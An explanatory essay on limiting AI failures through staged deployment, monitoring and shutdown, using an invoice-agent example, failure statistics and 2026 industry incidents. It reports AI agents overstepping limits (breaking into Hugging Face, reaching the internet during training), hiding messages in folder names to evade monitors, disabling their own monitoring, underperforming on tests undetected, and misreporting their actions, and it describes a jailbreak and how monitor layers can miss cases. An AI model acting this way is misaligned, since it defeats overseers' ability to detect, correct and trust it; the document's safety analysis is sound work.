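# Preventing AI failures or responding to them: monitoring, shutdown and staged deployment

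## What counts as preventing an AI failure, and what as responding to one?

Prevention and response are the two broad ways to limit the harm that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Prevention means lowering the chance that a stated failure happens. Response means acting after a failure has begun, to stop it or limit its harm. Developers and governments have to divide money, staff and attention between the two, and how they do this matters more as AI systems begin to write and run software, browse the web and make payments with little supervision.

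Much of the discussion concerns three measures. Staged deployment means widening access to an AI model in steps, with a decision to proceed, hold or withdraw at each step. Monitoring means collecting and checking evidence of what a model does, to detect trouble. Shutdown means stopping an AI system's activity, from a single run to every copy under the operator's control. Whether a measure is prevention or response depends on what one counts as the failure, and on whether one looks at when the measure costs money or when it takes effect. Staged deployment therefore doesn't always belong under prevention, nor shutdown under response.

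### Models, agents and the ways they fail

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and the most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a model from the system that a developer builds around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a payment system.

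A company might use an agent to pay invoices, connecting it to the accounts mailbox and a bank account. The agent reads each invoice, looks for a matching order and sends the money.

Such an agent can fail in several ways. Misuse is deliberate, as when a forger feeds the agent false invoices or an employee orders it to pay his own account. An accident results from an unintended error, as when the agent misreads a decimal point and pays £42,000 instead of £420. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system, for example because the agent has copied itself and the bank password to a machine the company cannot reach.

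### The life of a model

In the first phase of training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or sound through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. As this happens, the training algorithm adjusts the weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model. In the second phase, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers alternate between refining and testing the model until it meets their specification. They then build it into a system with tools, filters and an interface.

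Next, the developer's own staff often use the system. Outsiders know little about this internal use. In a limited release, the developer gives access to selected customers or testers. In a general release, it opens the system to the public through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The invoice agent might first handle made-up invoices in a test, then the developer's own invoices, then those of a dozen customers, then anyone's.

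Failures can happen at any of these stages. An agent under test already has tools, and an agent in internal use may have access to the developer's own code and accounts. The danger also keeps growing after general release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for handling incidents after release, identifies two sources of later problems. Testers may have missed something, or the model may become more capable because users connect it to new tools or the developer ships small updates without a new assessment. The stage at which a measure applies therefore doesn't reliably show whether it prevents failures or responds to them. For example, a filter added two years after release still prevents the misuse it blocks.

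### Hosted models and open weights

A developer's options after release depend largely on where the model's weights are stored. The weights of a hosted model stay on computers the developer controls, and users only send requests and receive answers. The developer can therefore log the traffic, block a user, add a filter or switch the model off. It can also roll back a faulty version, replacing it with an earlier one for every customer at once.

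An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run, study or adapt it while keeping sensitive data on their own machines. Researchers and poorer organisations benefit considerably from this. However, the developer cannot recall the weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Users can also ignore corrections, or remove the safeguards by training the model further.

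There are degrees between the two. Some developers offer only a chat application, others an API, and others let customers adapt a hosted model without handing over its weights. Theft could also suddenly put a hosted model's weights outside the developer's control, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

Whether a model's weights are open makes a large difference to prevention and response. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework because the developer could not enforce most of the restrictions on them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, add that open models make detection harder, since people can use and alter them without being monitored. If the invoice agent runs on open weights, the company can still stop its own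 copy, but the model's developer cannot stop copies that others run.

### From a spending limit to a refund

Suppose the company lets its agent pay up to £5,000 on its own and sends anything larger to a manager. If a forged invoice for £60,000 arrives, the limit holds the payment and the manager rejects it. This counts as prevention because no money leaves the account.

The forger then tries invoices for £4,000, one every ten minutes from 9.00, and the agent pays each as it comes. At 9.20, the third payment to a bank account that the company has never used before sets off an alert, which is monitoring. The manager reads the alert at 9.45 and immediately gives the stop command, which is response. By then the agent has made five payments, £20,000 in all. The 45 minutes are the detection lag, the time between the start of a failure and its recognition by someone able to act. The alert was unread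 for 25 of those minutes.

In the afternoon the bank reverses three of the payments, which returns £12,000 to the company. This step is called recovery, which means restoring what a failure has damaged.

Preparedness means building the plans, tools and authority for a response before anyone needs them. Here, three things had to be in place by 8.59 to keep the morning from going worse: a tested stop command, a manager with the authority to use it, and the number of the bank's fraud desk. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a failure and recover from it. In this case it would consist of spare cash and clerks who can pay the genuine suppliers by hand while the agent is off.

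The expected loss from a failure is its probability multiplied by the harm it would cause. Prevention lowers the probability, and response lowers the harm. If the company faces a one-in-five chance each year of a £20,000 fraud, its expected loss is £4,000 a year. A stricter check on new suppliers that halves the probability would reduce that to £2,000, as would a faster alert that halves the harm.

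Most of this vocabulary comes from disaster management, where the common reference is the United Nations' *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016). Its terms need adjusting for AI. SADC's *key concepts*, a restatement by the Southern African Development Community, ties prevention to the intention of avoiding disaster risk completely. That standard is too strict for AI. Bengio and colleagues judge that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require, so lowering the chance of a failure must also count as prevention.

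The term "response" covers more in disaster work than in the invoice example. UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, the glossary of the UN's disaster risk office, counts action taken "directly before" a disaster as response, so evacuating a coast as a storm approaches would qualify. The closest AI equivalent is withdrawing a model after a credible warning that someone is about to misuse it. Under the narrower definition, in which response starts once the failure has begun, that withdrawal is prevention.

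The boundaries of preparedness and resilience are also unclear, because both terms are sometimes used to include prevention. PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z* defines preparedness as the knowledge and capacities to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of the US federal government, extends the term to efforts to predict, detect or prevent AI emergencies. Its recommendations range from emergency drills, which prepare a response, to protecting model weights, which prevents theft. Forus, a network of non-governmental organisations, repeats the UN's wording, in which resilience begins with the ability to "resist" a hazard. Bengio and colleagues count resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting as the four functions of resilience, though they admit that these overlap, and they include measures that make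 a shock less likely under resisting.

The choice of label matters when budgets are added up. If one agency counts securing model weights as "emergency preparedness" and another counts it as "prevention", they will report different spending on prevention and response for the same work, which will skew comparisons of what the two cost.

### The label depends on the failure

Even with fixed definitions, whether a measure counts as prevention or response depends on which failure is meant. If the invoice agent has a daily cap of £10,000 and accepts forged invoices for £4,000 each, it pays two before the cap blocks the third. The cap prevents the company from losing more than £10,000 in a day, but it comes too late to prevent the agent from paying a forged invoice.

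The same point applies to more serious cases. Developers commonly test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to the internet and to other computers. Suppose an agent escapes and begins to probe another company's servers, but engineers halt it before it gets in. They have responded to the escape and prevented a break-in, and the other company would care only that the break-in was prevented.

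O'Brien and colleagues describe emergency shutdown as intervening in an existing failure to prevent a catastrophe, which makes it both response and prevention. They draw a comparison with nuclear reactors and financial markets. Staged release is also hard to classify. They list it among the safety filters that a model passes before deployment, which makes it sound purely preventive, but the first customers in a staged release already have the model. If it harms ten of them, the failure has happened to those ten, and holding back the next stage prevents it only for everybody else.

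Whether work on loss of control counts as prevention or response can depend on how the term is defined. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Read strictly, this means nearly all useful work would be prevention, because a stop command that reliably works is evidence that people had not lost control. Somani and colleagues use a broader definition, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They treat detection, escalation (passing the alarm to people who can act) and containment as separate tasks. Their definition can include a failure that people catch and reverse. It also fits the invoice agent better, since a company might lose control of the agent for an hour and then regain it by cancelling the bank password.

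### When the money is spent and when the measure acts

A shutdown mechanism is used after something has gone wrong, but someone must pay for it long before. Engineers have to build the command, make sure it reaches every copy and test it, and managers have to decide who may use it. Calling the mechanism "reactive" correctly describes when it acts but is misleading about when the money is spent. Sorting measures into "preventive" and "reactive" conflates these two questions, and the answers differ among the main measures.

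| Measure | When the money is spent | When the measure acts |
|---|---|---|
| Staged deployment | Before general release: staff to review each stage, and income that the developer forgoes while access is narrow | Before a failure reaches most users, though sometimes after it has reached the first ones |
| Monitoring | Before release to build it, then for as long as the model runs | Mostly once a failure has begun; before it, where a check can hold an action |
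| Shutdown | Before a failure to build and test it; again at the moment of use, in lost service | After a failure has begun, and before the larger harm that might follow |

Monitoring is the hardest to classify as prevention or response. An alert that reaches the manager after the third payment detects a fraud already in progress. Software that holds every payment to a new account until someone has reviewed it prevents the fraud, using much the same evidence and perhaps at much the same cost. The difference is whether the agent has to wait for the check, and a company with impatient suppliers may not want that delay.

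Preparedness means spending money before a failure in order to act after it, and it is easy to leave out when comparing prevention with response. It is fairer to compare prevention with a response that the company paid for in advance, including the standing costs that fall due even in years when nothing goes wrong. Someone who argues that prevention is cheaper may instead have an improvised response in mind, in which a company finds the fraud at the end of the month, has no stop command and still has to look up the bank's number.

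Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can spend as much as it likes on testing and a staged release, but afterwards it cannot shut down other people's copies itself. Any later response falls to others, such as the firms that run copies, the sites that host the files and the organisations that a misused copy might attack, and each of them must prepare in advance at its own expense.

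## What can staged deployment reveal before everyone has access?

Staged deployment lets a developer gather evidence about a model while its failures can affect only a few people. It reveals failures that happen often and to almost anyone much better than failures that are rare, slow to develop or deliberately caused. Many of the most serious worries about AI involve these harder-to-detect failures.

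### From internal use to open weights

A full staged deployment has five steps: internal use, outside testers, selected customers, general access and open weights. Developers skip or merge some of these steps, and many never release the weights.

Before internal use, managers decide whether to give the model access to the company's code and accounts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), models like its flagship GPT-6 Astra must pass an alignment evaluation before they are used internally. This evaluation checks whether the model acts as its developer and users intend.

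Outside testers then measure the model's dangerous abilities and try to defeat its safeguards, and the developer decides whether the safeguards need more work before any customer gets access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

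When a developer releases a model to selected customers, it decides who qualifies and which abilities they get. It then decides how strict the filters should be at general access, when users include strangers, some of whom mean harm. Publishing the weights is the last choice and the only one the developer cannot reverse.

The same model can be at two stages of deployment at once. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

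### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs of English, in stages. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) announced the model, but OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. That year it published the weights of four versions of increasing size: 124 million parameters (weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

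Because OpenAI released GPT-2's weights openly, it could control how capable the public model was at each stage, but not how many people had it. Between stages it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. By that measure, the final stage added little danger.

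OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This was limited reassurance, because the company couldn't observe copies running on other people's computers and had until then released only the smaller versions to the public. The delay lost some of its value in August, when two computer scientists from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

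### The restricted releases of 2026

In 2026 the leading American developers have staged access to hosted models, mainly because of the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to around 50 organisations, according to Dataconomy (2026). By June, Mythos had found 23,019 issues in software, including 6,202 of high or critical severity (InfoQ, 2026). Besides testing the model, a restricted stage can therefore give the people who maintain software time to repair it before attackers get an equally good tool, which is a form of prevention even if the model itself never misbehaves.

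OpenAI also delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access two days later, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Staging also has a commercial downside. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* describes frustrated users and an apology from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

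Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September through its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets participating organisations, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share their access. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that Google planned to widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. People on the free plan still had to wait, though, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

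The restricted stage had lasted 13 days. In that time, partners can find obvious faults and patch some of their software, but nobody can observe harms that take a month to appear.

### One model suspended, another shelved

Claude Fable 5 had been public for three days when Anthropic switched it off on 12 June 2026 because of a US government order. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Amazon's security team flagged the jailbreak to the White House, according to InfoQ. The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic a letter, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably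 check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. It later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

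The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had fixed the flaw that set off the suspension, in under three weeks, by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but harmless coding requests are also blocked more often than before, which makes the product somewhat less useful.

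OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but stopped it before any customer had access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

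The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within permitted limits. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers got their upgrade some weeks later than planned, a minor inconvenience compared with recalling a model that people already rely on.

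### Capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments

Developers try to settle some of these decisions in advance with "if-then" commitments. A developer specifies a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and commits that if a model crosses it, the developer will add stronger safeguards before going further.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed this threshold after expert-led tests in which, among other things, the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Under the framework,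 crossing the threshold required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to PC Gamer, the original wording required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

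Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it commits itself only to the first. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic also thought that no company could implement some of the higher-level safeguards alone, and that governments had been slow to act.

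Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Both commitments cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or help to double the pace of AI progress. In other cases the company "would strongly consider" a pause.

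Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, so these commitments will probably seldom bind. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has basically replaced hard barriers to release with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He describes the change fairly, but the old commitment was also less firm than it looked, because a developer can dispute for months whether a model has crossed an ambiguous threshold. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, which a list of capability thresholds would not have detected.

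### How many uses does it take to see a failure?

Suppose a model fails on average once in 100,000 uses, and each use is independent. The chance that a single use goes well is 0.99999, so the chance that *n* uses all go well is 0.99999ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ.

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
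| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 100 |

The main statistical argument for staged deployment is that it can reveal a rare failure before it has happened many times. If a model fails once in every 100,000 uses, testers who try it 1,000 times will almost certainly find nothing wrong. If the developer then opens it to everyone, it will fail about 100 times in the first 10 million uses, which a product with hundreds of millions of users can reach in a day. A middle stage of a few hundred thousand uses would probably have exposed the problem after one or two failures.

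The developer doesn't know the failure rate and has to infer it from what happens. Suppose 10,000 independent uses pass without a failure. The highest plausible rate is the *p* at which *n* uses would have only a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which for small rates gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which would mean about 3,000 failures over 10 million uses.

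OpenAI ran a simulation of Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. The model received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample this large is good for comparing behaviour that is fairly common in both models. By the rule of three, however, a kind of misbehaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur once in every 18,000.

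### An update that a small first batch would have stopped

A failure that affects most users will show up within very few uses. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its Falcon software to Windows computers around the world. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system, so the fault crashed the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost service.

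CrowdStrike described the cause in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Part of the software expected 21 inputs but received only 20. When the new update made it look for the 21st, it read memory it should not have touched. Earlier updates of this type had worked on customers' machines because none had used the 21st input. An automated checker also had a bug and passed the faulty file.

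CrowdStrike let its customers take new versions of the main software in stages, but it sent these smaller content updates to everyone at once. If it had started with 100 computers, it would very likely have seen the problem within minutes. Even if the update had crashed only one machine in 20, the chance of at least one crash among 100 would have been over 99%. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but somebody had to restart many of the crashed computers in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged rollout for these updates.

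### Early users who differ from later ones

The calculations assume that each use is independent and that early uses resemble later ones. Both assumptions are less plausible in a restricted release. Suppose 50 organisations each use a model 200 times without trouble. If the failure depends on how an organisation has connected the model to its other software, 200 uses at one organisation reveal little more than the first few, so the developer has about 50 observations rather than 10,000. By the rule of three, the failure could still affect up to about 6% of organisations, even if the 50 were a random sample. In practice, developers pick early partners for their competence, so later customers may well fare worse.

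CrowdStrike's earlier updates illustrate the same problem. They had a long record of success, but none of them had used the one input that was broken.

Someone must also recognise a failure when it occurs. If reviewers notice only one failure in ten, a true rate of 1 in 100,000 looks like 1 in a million. Their chance of spotting at least one failure in 100,000 uses is then about 10%, compared with 63% if they noticed every failure.

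In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, that made it overly flattering. The model praised bad ideas and validated users' doubts and anger. OpenAI published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (both 2025). The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

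OpenAI had tested the update before release, including with a small number of real users. The automated tests looked good and these users seemed to like the new version, though people often like being flattered. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead because the test results and user response were good. It later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

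A longer trial would have helped only if OpenAI had measured something other than approval or given more weight to uneasy testers. The company has since committed to treating behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when its other measurements look good.

### Attackers, test conditions and the developer's own staff

Attackers try one wording after another until something works and may then share it, so a failure that never happened in a million ordinary uses can suddenly happen thousands of times a day. The rule of three doesn't apply to attacks because attackers don't make requests at random. A better measure is how much skilled work it takes to break the safeguards. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually.

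Trusted partners are unlikely to misuse a model, so restricting access to them makes a release safer but also less informative about misuse. Fifty companies that want to repair their own software will show a developer very little about what criminals would try. Outside testers have to imitate criminals, and their results depend on the situations they set up.

For example, OpenAI tested whether models would attack surrounding computer systems when given very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran different simulations, also without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others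 install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The results are compatible because the situations differed, but someone who had seen only the first would have concluded that Astra was generally safer.

The institute also cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised that some of the scenarios were simulated. OpenAI has found that Astra can underperform in a test when told to, without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but it makes a clean test result weaker evidence than it was for earlier models.

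The first step, internal use, already carries risks. Thousands of Google employees were using Argon before the company announced it, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warns in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that someone could steal an unreleased model. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm without any malicious user, during internal development as well as after release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal evaluation. Limiting the number of customers does not contain this kind of failure, because it can happen before any customer has access.

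## What can monitoring detect, and how quickly?

Monitoring can catch failures that a staged release would not expose, including those inside a developer's own research systems. Automated monitors can now flag an agent's misbehaviour within minutes. Deciding how to respond often takes longer, because dangerous behaviour is rare and most alerts about it are false.

### From a log entry to a decision

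Monitoring has five steps. The operator's computers log what an AI system does, and software flags anything in the log that looks wrong. A person then reviews the flag. If the problem seems real, the reviewer escalates it to someone with the authority to act, who decides whether to let the system continue, restrict it or stop it.

At the company with the invoice agent, one manager handled everything after the flag. At a large developer, this work is often split among teams, and an alarm can be held up as it passes between them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff saw warning signs before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but did not yet understand the broader implications.

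Each step in monitoring misses some cases, and the misses compound. If a company logs 80% of its agents' runs, its software flags 90% of the dangerous runs it logs, and reviewers recognise 90% of those, it will catch only about 65% of dangerous runs. A gap in coverage can be worse than a weak monitor. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the July incident began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on monitors for misaligned behaviour. The company reconstructed much of what the agents had done only after the break-in was over.

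### The evidence a monitor can use

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User requests | Someone asking for help with a crime | Agents that misbehave without being asked |
| Model outputs | Malicious code or dangerous instructions | Harm that depends on how someone uses a harmless-looking answer |
| Written reasoning | A plan, before the agent carries it out | Plans the model does not write down |
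| Tool use | Commands, deleted files, payments | The purpose of an ordinary-looking command |
| Network and account activity | Connections to unexpected computers, new administrator accounts | Misuse of a channel the agent has permission to use |
| Reports from outside | Harm on systems the developer cannot see | Anything the victim has not noticed |

OpenAI needed several of these to understand the July incident. Its technical report describes an alert on 19 July about unusual account activity in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the agents. Nothing yet connected the activity with Hugging Face, which had publicly disclosed a break-in three days earlier. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because an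 attacker had taken them.

The agents had also passed messages to one another by writing them into folder names in Artifactory. They had permission to use the service, so a monitor that looked only for forbidden connections would have missed the messages.

Developers can also look inside the model. An activation probe is a small classifier that examines the numbers a model computes while it works and looks for patterns associated with bad behaviour. OpenAI runs such classifiers on every token (a word or piece of a word) that a monitored model produces. Unlike most of the evidence in the table, a probe's evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes or does. However, developers have to train the probe on examples, and it may miss a new kind of misbehaviour.

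### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a developer runs agents 1,000,000 times, and 10 of these runs are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. This sounds like a good monitor, but it gives 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones:

Share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on harmless runs produces far more false alerts than real ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts from a million runs takes about 168 hours. If the developer handles a million runs a day, it needs 21 people working eight-hour days to keep up. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real one.

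The developer can reduce this burden mainly by making the monitor less prone to false alarms or by passing the alerts through a second filter before anyone reads them.

| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Share real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| Better monitor: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 18 hours |
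| Original with a stricter threshold: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 6 | 100 | 6% | 18 hours |
| Original plus a second filter that keeps 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 8 | 50 | 14% | 10 hours |

The better monitor is hard to build. The developer can easily make the threshold stricter by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alert, but in this example that misses three more dangerous runs. The second filter works well because it examines about 1,000 runs instead of a million, so the developer can use much more computing on each one. However, it cannot recover the dangerous run that the original monitor missed, and if both filters rely on the same evidence, they may misclassify the same behaviour.

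The same monitor's alerts are more reliable when failures are common. If 1,000 of the million runs were dangerous, it would give 900 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so almost half the alerts would be real. A failure that spreads across many agents is therefore easier to recognise than one that happens to a single agent.

### OpenAI's layers of filters

OpenAI uses layered monitoring on a large scale. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer uses activation probes. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened and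 can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also has the AI reviewer check a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. In the example of a million runs, that would add about 50,000 reviews. At ten minutes each, they would take people more than 8,000 hours, so the method is practical only if a machine does the reading. The sample helps the developer estimate what the probes miss, but the estimate is poor for very rare failures. If the probes missed one dangerous run, the sample would have only a 1 in 20 chance of including it.

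OpenAI doesn't rely on the probes for its most important training runs or for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Instead, the AI reviewer checks this activity directly at the end of each turn. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, because a turn can last a long time.

Monitoring requires ongoing computing power, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. A company that needs 1,000 chips to run its agents would need about 200 more to monitor them. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use, including by customers.

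The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot review and had not verified the company's fixes. AI agents can also weaken monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that did this to OpenAI's internal monitoring while carrying out tasks.

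### Time to flag, time to review and time to decide

Detection lag has three parts. Time to flag runs from the start of the failure to the alert, and time to review runs from the alert until someone looks at it. Time to decide runs from then until that person, or a colleague with more authority, concludes that the failure is real. For the forged invoices, these took 20 minutes, 25 minutes and almost no time.

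Shortening each part requires different spending. More frequent checks reduce the time to flag, and staff on call at night reduce the time to review. Clear rules and good evidence reduce the time to decide. False alarms mainly lengthen the time to review, because real alerts wait in the same queue. A single reviewer working through the 1,009 alerts in the example would reach each one after an average of 84 hours of work.

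In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet through a fault in the settings for DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, the model ran for 2.5 hours before OpenAI stopped it. These times may be measured from different moments. If they are measured from the same one, people took more than two hours after the alert to decide what to do and stop the model.

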